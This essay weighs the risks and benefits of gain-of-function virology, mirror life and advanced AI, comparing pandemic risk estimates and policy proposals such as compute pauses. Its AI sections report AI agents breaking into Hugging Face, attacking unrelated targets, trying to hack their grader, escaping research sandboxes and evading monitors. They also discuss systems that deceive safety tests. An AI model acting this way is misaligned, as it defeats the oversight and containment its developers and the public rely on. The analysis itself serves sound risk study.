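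Openness is much less attractive when the design itself is dangerous. Buterin usually recommends openness, but he writes that he does not want a "free for all" in gain-of-function research.

The people at risk also have no say in this research. Selgelid found a clear consensus in the literature, shared by some of the scientists who defend the work, that decisions about it should be more open and involve more of the public.

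### How likely is a pandemic?

Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to put a number on the danger of accidents. They used the formula

expected deaths per laboratory-year = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does.

The first term, the chance that a laboratory has an infection in a given year, comes from reports to the CDC by American laboratories that handled especially dangerous agents. Between 2004 and 2010, workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The second term, the chance that an infection leads to a pandemic, comes from models of how influenza spreads, which gave estimates from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that one laboratory will start a pandemic in a given year.

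For the third term, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had done, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They reported a result of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since their own inputs give about 17 million, and their expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with 17 million. The expected toll is an average. In almost every year nobody would die, but there would be a small chance of an enormous disaster.

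Fouchier made a similar calculation for his own laboratory and got a very different answer.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Chance that the infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | No figure given |

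Fouchier considered the assumed death toll unrealistic but did not offer another figure. Multiplying his highest probability by the other side's worst case of 1.4 billion deaths gives an expected toll of about 0.04 deaths per laboratory-year, or about one death per laboratory every 24 years.

He estimates a probability of escape about 40 million times lower than theirs, because he puts the chance of infection about 2,000 times lower and the chance of spread about 20,000 times lower.

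Fouchier started from the same records but pointed out that none of the reported infections involved viruses. He therefore used a rate below one infection per 70,000 person-years and applied it to the ten people with access to his laboratory. He divided the result by 10 because his staff handled the virus in sealed cabinets, worked with animals in pairs and had extensive training. He also divided by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. For the chance of spread, he divided by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would release less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed, and by 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

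Together, the two factors of 100 and the factor of 10 contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much the better equipment and training reduced the risk, but assumed at least a factor of 10. Lipsitch and Inglesby called that factor arbitrary. They used clinical evidence to replace his first factor of 100 with one between 5 and 8, which applied only to infections that doctors noticed and treated in time.

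The biggest problem with Fouchier's calculation is that most of these protections depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose quarantine stops 99% of the spread when the laboratory knows about an infection, but the laboratory misses one infection in ten. Quarantine then cuts the chance of spread to about 11% of what it was (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%), a reduction by a factor of about 9 instead of 100. Antiviral drugs would fail in the same cases, so the two protections aren't independent and he can't multiply their effects.

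Fouchier's use of the accident records is also less reassuring than it looks. When a study observes no accidents, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about three divided by the length of the study. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is about 0.15%, so even a record without any viral infections is compatible with a rate close to the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. They add that laboratories underreport infections, and that the 0.2% already reflects the fact that many workers were vaccinated or treated, so Fouchier counted some of this protection twice.

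They admitted that their own figures may well be too high. Researchers usually do these experiments in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The upper end of their estimates is also right only if an engineered virus would infect as many people as ordinary pandemic flu and kill as large a share of them as H5N1 kills among confirmed patients. Fouchier argued that doctors miss mild cases of H5N1, so the true share is lower. His critics replied that nobody had found good evidence of many such cases, though they didn't consider the matter settled.

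A later assessment by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, summarised in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, or between once in 50,000 years and once in 1,000 years. This seems lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, since theirs was for a single laboratory, but it is far closer to theirs than to once in 33 billion years. Gryphon also concluded that deliberate misuse was about as serious a danger as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubled the estimate, then multiplied it by four to include research in other countries, to get 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Multiplying by four assumes that foreign laboratories are about as safe as American ones.

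Small yearly risks also add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If all 14 continued for ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between about 1.4% and 13% using Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, and far less than 1% using Gryphon's lower figure. People who accept either estimate can reasonably ask what benefits the research would bring in return for the risk.

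### What virologists hope to gain

Fouchier argues that nature is a greater threat than laboratories. Influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century, and he expects the next one to be natural. *Broad-acting antivirals*, a 2026 review, puts the chance of a new pandemic at 2.5% to 3.3% a year. If experiments help scientists predict or prevent natural pandemics, they could save more lives than they endanger.

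Suppose gain-of-function experiments add a 0.1% chance of a pandemic each year to a natural risk of 3%, and that both kinds of pandemic are equally bad. The research then has to prevent about one natural pandemic in 30 to offset the risk it adds. If it adds only 0.002%, preventing one in 1,500 is enough.

Supporters hope health agencies can use the markers found in this research to decide which of the many viruses in birds and pigs deserve attention. The CDC has already used them in this way. It sent teams to Cambodia when H5N1 samples from there contained mutations that the ferret experiments had identified, and its scientists used such markers to judge the danger of H7N9, another bird flu. Earlier warning could also help governments choose which vaccines to prepare. Supporters also think the experiments answered the important question of whether H5N1 could ever spread through the air between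 mammals, which some experts had doubted.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that only the experiment could prove this point about ferrets. But some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccines, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the result had changed anyone's preparations. They also doubt that the markers predict much, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the best-known markers, so officials relying on it might have paid more attention to the wrong viruses.

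They found another problem with Fouchier's defence. If a virus adapted to ferrets is unlikely to spread well between people, it is less dangerous, but its markers are also less useful for predicting human pandemics. If only a quarter of these experiments produced viruses dangerous to humans, the risk would fall by three quarters, but health agencies that followed the markers would be tracking the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier replies that ferrets can still teach scientists the basics of how viruses travel through the air, as mice do in immunology. That is a reasonable defence of basic research but weaker support for claims about surveillance.

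Lipsitch and Inglesby also say that supporters compare the research with the wrong alternative. The money for these experiments could instead pay for safer virology, better surveillance, or work on a universal flu vaccine. Any of these may also produce unexpected benefits. By 2015 Lipsitch wanted the work stopped altogether and called it "exceptionally risky" with little benefit to public health, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dangerous pathogen research should be stopped for good*.

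Microbiologists still worry that bans will also stop useful work. In July 2026 the US government announced that it would no longer fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defined the forbidden categories broadly and would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, preferred to invest in safer facilities and training. Someone who agrees with Lipsitch could share the concern about definitions, because a careless definition can make the exception much larger than intended.

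### Did it help against Covid?

Covid was a test of whether gain-of-function research is useful. Years of work on coronaviruses helped vaccine designers, who already knew which part of the virus to present to the immune system and how to hold that part in a stable shape. But they learned this mainly by studying the structure of proteins, which doesn't require making a virus more dangerous.

The best evidence for gain-of-function research comes from experiments in mice. The original SARS virus and early versions of the Covid virus did not infect mice well or make them very ill, so researchers adapted both viruses to mice. They tested the antiviral drug remdesivir against the adapted SARS virus before the pandemic, and Moderna's vaccine against the adapted Covid virus in 2020. This work fits the narrow definition of gain-of-function research used here because an adapted virus can infect a new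 host. It probably sped up early testing, although large trials in people provided the decisive evidence.

However, adapting a virus to mice is different from trying to make it spread better between mammals, and Fouchier notes that viruses adapted to one species often become weaker in others. The experiments that most worry Lipsitch and Inglesby had no comparable success during the pandemic. Some laboratory studies had correctly warned that bat coronaviruses might infect people, but governments didn't stockpile coronavirus vaccines in response. To lose as few benefits as possible, an exception should therefore allow most work with mouse-adapted viruses and restrict experiments likely to produce a virus that spreads between people.

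### Where Covid came from

Nobody has established how the pandemic began. Many of the earliest known patients had visited or lived near the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Researchers found both the virus and genetic traces of raccoon dogs, which can catch it, in samples from the same part of the market. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the samples can't show whether an animal or a person brought the virus there.

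Wuhan also has a leading laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2018 its researchers took part in a grant proposal to alter such viruses, and people who suspect a leak note that one of the planned changes resembles an unusual feature of the Covid virus. The American agency that received the proposal rejected it. Nobody has shown that the researchers did the work anyway, or that they had the Covid virus before the outbreak.

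In June 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization reported that most of the available evidence suggested covid-19 came from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China hadn't provided all the information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin. The CIA said in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, though with low confidence. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 experts for a 2024 report, and on average they put the chance of a natural origin at 77% and of a research accident at 21%.

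If the virus did come from a laboratory, the accident killed millions of people, and it would be much harder to call such risks negligible. But the accident might not have involved gain-of-function research. A researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or storing bat samples. In that case, people concerned about laboratory accidents should also want stricter rules for collecting unknown viruses, because a ban on enhancing viruses wouldn't cover that work.

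If the virus came from animals, Fouchier's claim that nature is the greater threat would look somewhat stronger, but most of the critics' arguments would be unaffected. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate five years before Covid, using accident records and past influenza pandemics. The mistakes at the CDC, the danger that someone will copy published work, and the doubts about the markers don't depend on where the virus came from either. A politician who supports the exception only because he is sure the virus leaked from a lab is relying on the least certain argument for it.

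### Slowing all science or one part of it

The economist Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked whether dangerous biology might be a reason to slow all science. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause delays better medicine and higher incomes, but it also delays what he calls the "time of perils", when individuals or small groups become able to engineer viruses deadlier than anything in nature.

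He explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science eventually improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life. But it also means that the child spends an extra year in the time of perils. If the child dies in that year, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are lost. The benefits and the harm are therefore equal when

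added yearly chance of death = (0.125% + 0.261%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.19%.

Clancy's fuller models give similar thresholds of about 0.15% and, in the version he prefers, 0.12%. He compares these with forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. The participants included specialists, only 14 of whom worked on biosecurity, and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events over shorter periods.

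| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent to another year like 2021 for Covid deaths | Every 48 years | Every 2.5 years |
| Added yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

Both groups' estimates of the added chance of death are far below the threshold, so on this measure science should continue. In Clancy's preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

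Extinction makes the answer much less clear, because it would also destroy everything that might come later. Using the experts' forecasts, Clancy finds that a pause would be better if the long-run future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the present population's welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is roughly 19,000 to 90,000 years. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for millions of years might still favour a pause. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, but treats both groups' forecasts as the best available default rather than settled fact.

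His model stops all science, so a pause gives up every new medicine to delay one danger. Stopping a small field could avoid much more danger for each benefit lost. Suppose, for illustration, that a field provides 0.1% of the benefits of science and 10% of the added danger. Its danger is 100 times larger in proportion to its benefits than for science as a whole, so the threshold for stopping it falls from 0.12% to 0.0012%. Both groups' forecasts are above that, so stopping the field would be right by either estimate. If the field caused only 1% of the danger, the threshold would be 0.012%, and stopping it would be right by the experts' forecast but not by the superforecasters'.

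Nobody knows the real shares for gain-of-function research. Clancy is mostly concerned with people who misuse general progress in biology, and virologists who stopped enhancing influenza would delay only part of that. He also considers that scientists may have already published the dangerous knowledge, in which case a pause delays nothing and more science is better. For selective accelerationists, an exception is therefore most useful before anyone has made the discovery.

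### Mirror life

Some people have recently tried to make an exception of mirror life before anyone has created it. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from one form of amino acid and its DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists have already made mirror versions of several proteins, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

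In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome researcher Craig Venter, and Kate Adamala, who had given up her own work towards making mirror cells. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. If it escaped and found enough to eat, it might spread through much of the living world.

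The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require a large investment. They asked funders not to support work towards creating the bacteria unless strong evidence showed the bacteria would be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, so medicine would lose little.

This item fits the tests for an exception better than gain-of-function research does. Nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the harm, the organism would copy itself, and most of the expected benefits are available without it. Several of the people who asked to limit the work also had professional reasons to want it to continue. But there have been no accidents to count, so the case depends on reasoning from what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, not on accident rates like those Lipsitch and Fouchier disputed.

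Many scientists took the warning seriously. In 2025 researchers discussed it at meetings including conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics advisers recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the Doomsday Clock, named mirror life as a threat and complained that countries still had no coordinated plan.

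The objections were mostly about how much else to stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued that mirror organisms were still a long way off and that fear of them shouldn't hold back useful research. One particular dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. It could make mirror drugs much cheaper, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

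## Why is AI an exception, and which AI?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so its opponents have no record of accidents to cite, just as opponents of mirror life have none. They argue instead from how AI systems work and from what people could still do after one went wrong. Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Buterin give different reasons, so they object to somewhat different kinds of AI.

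### A fault that stays hidden

When a reactor or an airliner fails, people can usually see it. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that an AI that simply exploded would be no worse than a faulty plane or nuclear plant. He fears an AI that only pretends to work well, and that its makers might fail to catch because it is smarter than they are. It might perform so well that people would run millions of copies before discovering that all of them were faulty.

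Aircraft of one design share their faults, as copies of an AI do, but the faults tend to show up in one plane at a time, so airlines can ground the rest. Copies of an AI could all wait until the same moment to misbehave, leaving no early failure to prompt people to shut down the others.

A hidden fault also makes tests less informative. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system has dangerous aims, and their tests would expose 95% of dangerous systems and never fail a safe one. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 0.6%. But a dangerous system might recognise the tests and behave well during them. If the tests expose only one dangerous system in ten, the chance after a pass is still about 9%, only slightly below the original 10%.

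For this to happen, a system must have aims that last from one task to the next, detect when people are watching it, and be able to deceive them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the AI models of 2023 were too weak for that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that they couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of significant deception, but that the picture today is "totally different". He has a commercial interest in describing his products as powerful, but a capacity for deception is unlikely to help sell them.

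### Only one attempt

In *Are you anti-technology?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the field of AI woefully immature. They explain why in their book, which describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted", according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's critical review from September 2025. A programmer who writes a chess program by hand can point to the line that values a queen above a pawn. Developers of modern AI instead run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can simply read the system's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would end up with strange goals its makers never chose, and that keeping people alive wouldn't be the most efficient way to achieve them.

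Engineers in other immature fields learned from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers won't be able to, because humanity gets only one attempt with a system strong enough to overpower it. Developers can test weaker systems repeatedly, but good behaviour from a system too weak to take over is poor evidence that a system strong enough to do so will behave well.

Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, thinks this argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. In Yudkowsky's older writings, an AI improves its own code, which makes it better at doing so, and it soon surpasses all of humanity. If AI systems improve gradually and several of them compete, people may have many chances to catch and correct misbehavior. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the abilities of a village idiot and Einstein, but Collier points out that it has spent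 plenty of time there. Yudkowsky answered that his argument doesn't require a fast rise, and Collier disagreed.

Yudkowsky is partly right, because even gradual progress could at some point produce systems that people can't switch off. But if progress is gradual, the last safe system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, so lessons from the safe one are more likely to apply. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason for great care, but it doesn't justify the certainty in the title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

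Collier also doubts that their view really rests on the way developers "grow" AI, since Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. Today's systems also learn from human writing, and their misbehaviour has had understandable causes so far. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back, which is profitable.

Amodei objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a fair criticism of Alexander's example of ten imaginary technologies with even odds. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can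 be built safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say the same.

### Losing power without a disaster

Buterin also has a worry that doesn't depend on AI being deceptive or having strange goals. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he described AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake human abilities and become the leading species on the planet. Looking back on that essay in January 2025, he named doom and irreversible disempowerment as outcomes he feared.

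People disempowered by AI might live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. Suppose companies that leave their decisions to AI outcompete those that consult people, and governments and armies hand over their decisions to keep up with their own rivals. People would give up control a little at a time, perhaps sensibly at each step, and might eventually be unable to take it back.

Buterin thinks that giving everyone access to powerful AI might prevent a small group of people from becoming dictators, but that it wouldn't solve the problem of humans as a whole losing power to AI. His worry is also the hardest to test, because people could reasonably disagree about when helpful advice had turned into dependence.

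### Which AI to stop

Yudkowsky and Soares don't want anyone to build superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing it. Such a ban is hard to enforce because inspectors can't recognise a superintelligence until somebody has built it.

Regulators can measure computing power in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips, more than a thousand times this limit. Collier connects the low limit with Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that an AI able to improve its own code would hardly need more chips. She writes that mainstream safety organisations think such rules are impossible to implement,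 and would wreck the world economy if governments did implement them.

A higher threshold does less damage but can quickly become outdated. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Buterin thought critics were wrong to call it a threat to open-source software, but later decided it was too closely tied to the technology of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for only about $6 million, and some new models did more of their computing when answering questions and less during training.

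Buterin prefers to distinguish between tools and agents. An agent pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. He wants developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind", which would make people more capable but leave them in charge. This fits his fear of disempowerment, but the distinction is hard to maintain. Customers like agents because they can hand over whole tasks, and a programmer can turn a tool into a simple agent by feeding its answers back to it as new instructions.

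The table applies three of these rules to examples. The entries are inferences from the general rules, and the people who proposed those rules might make exceptions.

| System | Ban on superintelligence | Eight-chip limit | Buterin's preference for tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small program that reads medical scans | Allowed | Allowed | Encouraged |
| A large general model that answers a doctor's questions | Allowed | Only with monitoring | Encouraged |
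| The same model working alone for days | Allowed | Only with monitoring | Discouraged |
| An AI better than people at nearly everything | Banned | Monitors would try to prevent it | Acceptable only if closely combined with people |

None of these rules would make anyone build the useful kinds of AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that draws on progress studies and d/acc, argues that building them requires deliberate acceleration. Companies have little reason to build AI that checks whether scientists can repeat published experiments, or that looks for treatments nobody can patent. IFP wants the government to fund such work and to give researchers access to scientific data that agencies and universities keep on their own hard drives. It also wants more research on preventing misuse and on making AI do what its developers intend. It says this research accounts for only about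 2% of AI papers and $100 million a year.

IFP's advice depends on the field. In cybersecurity, AI can help both attackers and owners find flaws in a system, and owners can often fix them quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough. Parts of biology seem to favour attackers, because a virus could spread faster than governments could distribute vaccines. In those areas, IFP also wants controls, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and the sequences they request.

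IFP uses "selective acceleration" more narrowly, for the decision to speed up public gene-sequencing tools through the Human Genome Project. It doesn't call for a halt to superintelligence, and it gives the proposed pause after GPT-4 as an example of underestimating what is lost when progress stalls. People can therefore want to steer AI much as Buterin does without making it an exception.

### Liability and a soft pause

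Buterin wrote little about how to slow AI in his first d/acc essay. People who worked on AI safety told him that the defences he proposed might be fine if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that it might arrive in about six. He found this the most convincing criticism of the essay, so in January 2025 he asked what rules he would support if the danger were high and superintelligence might be only five years away.

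Buterin would start with liability, which makes people pay for damage they cause. He would put much of it on users, because they decide what to do with an AI. But some users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also put some of it on the companies that develop and run the models.

His most unusual suggestion is to extend liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hacked a laboratory's machines and used them to make a pathogen, the laboratory would be liable too. Every laboratory would then have a reason to improve its security before anything went wrong.

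Liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Buterin also admits that the law may not reach militaries, which he considers the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if he became convinced that liability wasn't enough. He calls this a "soft pause". A training run that now takes three months on a given share of the world's chips would take two and a half years with a 90% cut and 25 years with a 99% cut.

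One way to do this would be to put a security chip in new industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, including at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could only allow all of them to run or none. This would make it hard for a government to exempt its own military. The chips would not affect consumer computers, and developers would lose very little until an emergency.

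Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He expects that what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. A pause would therefore help only if people used it to build defences. He thinks a year of working with wartime urgency could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

Other problems are harder to solve. Hardware sold before the rule took effect wouldn't contain the security chip, so companies could keep using it until it wore out. Since all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin distrusts gatekeepers, but his plan would give each body a lot of power. A cut would also take AI away from people using it to design vaccines or find security flaws. The plan also depends on a warning, because Buterin would use the pause if a nearly superintelligent system began doing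 dangerous things. Alexander fears a system that would behave well until a pause could no longer stop it.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

During a test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei cites this break-in as one of two reasons for slowing AI. He writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at this forecast, and the jump from one break-in to the whole internet is large.

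The incident supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because OpenAI had failed both to give its agents the aims it wanted and to contain them. It supports Alexander's argument less well, because agents that misbehave during a test are very different from a system that passes every test while secretly planning a catastrophe. It also fits Collier's view that the motives of present systems aren't very alien, because any student can understand the temptation to tamper with a grader.

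In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions two interpretations of the year's hacks, that an uncontrollable technology acted autonomously or that the industry was negligent. Both may be true. Better security can fix a badly isolated test environment, but it doesn't remove an agent's tendency to break out.

### The training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources into safety.

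In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. Meanwhile, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. By then it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

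OpenAI made mistakes, discovered them and corrected at least some of them, as engineers do in other fields. This is evidence that developers can learn from current systems. But people could still switch off every system involved, so these events don't test whether anyone would get another chance after losing control of a superintelligence.

### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei was among the 1,134 initial signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200.

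The letter's signatories wanted to be able to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. This is close to Buterin's soft pause, though the signatories asked for the tools without choosing a particular one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone. Their support shows that concern had spread well beyond the industry's critics. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence itself, although some signatories had probably seen results that outsiders hadn't.

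Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Besides the Hugging Face incident, he was worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed that:

- independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
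- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

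Amodei also asked for laws to stop an AI from building its successor without human involvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which he admits is much shorter. He would rather limit models by what they can do than by how much computing power they use, and would let regulators block a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. He didn't say what the thresholds should be.

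If AI does speed up its own development, the sudden rise that Collier doubted becomes more plausible. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mostly because the company used its own AI. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check this finding properly. Even if it is right, doubling the rate means that a year's progress takes six months, which is still far slower than the rise in Yudkowsky's older writings. It matters more whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and we can't tell that from a single doubling.

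Unlike Yudkowsky, Amodei doesn't want to stop the development of superintelligence. He says a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build superintelligence first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country. If he would, they disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible; otherwise, they disagree about the danger itself.

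Others doubt that Anthropic wants strict rules. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that Anthropic's lobbyists favour minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays. Bullock's claim is a good reason to watch which bills the company supports, but Amodei's arguments could be right even if it is true.

These events are weak evidence for or against Buterin's fear of disempowerment. After agents broke into computers, people changed the software and delayed training, so people were still making the important decisions. To test his worry, researchers would need to find out whether institutions that depend on AI can still overrule it, and whether they ever do.

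### What if AI is a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that AI is different in kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, even though it may transform society as those did. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it. They oppose thinking of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

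They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it. According to oliviahelens' critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. This could happen if governments let only a few licensed companies train powerful models. Fewer independent researchers could then look for faults, and a fault at one company could affect almost everyone. Small companies that wanted to build defences might not get the models they needed.

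The obvious weakness is the prediction. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply with the same title, posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if it isn't an ordinary technology. A country could take twenty years to adopt AI in its offices and still face a dangerous new system in year ten. Resilience also can't help if a disaster kills everyone.

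A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Someone could think AI is normal and still want strict rules for it, as most people do for cars and medicines.

The July intrusion fits either view. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can say that a company ran a careless test, found security flaws and fixed them. Someone who disagrees can reply that no earlier technology formed a swarm and attacked a target nobody had chosen. The events of 2026 make it harder to argue that AI agents only do what people tell them, but they don't show that a superintelligence is near or that nobody could control one.

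Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic measures is therefore most persuasive against rules that sacrifice benefits from the first day. If they are right about AI, an eight-chip limit would give up enormous benefits for almost nothing. Buterin's soft pause would sacrifice much less as long as nobody used it, although governments would still have to trust three international bodies not to use it without good reason.

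## Would slowing AI cost more lives than it saves?

Selective accelerationists complain that people die waiting for new medicines, and opponents can make the same complaint about slowing AI. If superintelligence could cure cancer or stop ageing, then people it would have saved die every year it is delayed. Anyone who blames regulators for delaying a vaccine has to explain why delaying superintelligence is acceptable. Selective accelerationists can't easily dismiss this objection, because it relies on their own reasoning about deaths caused by delay.

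Advocates of slowing AI could answer that extinction is so terrible that deaths from delay hardly matter beside it. Or they could accept the comparison and argue that a delay would prevent more deaths than it caused.

### The argument from the far future

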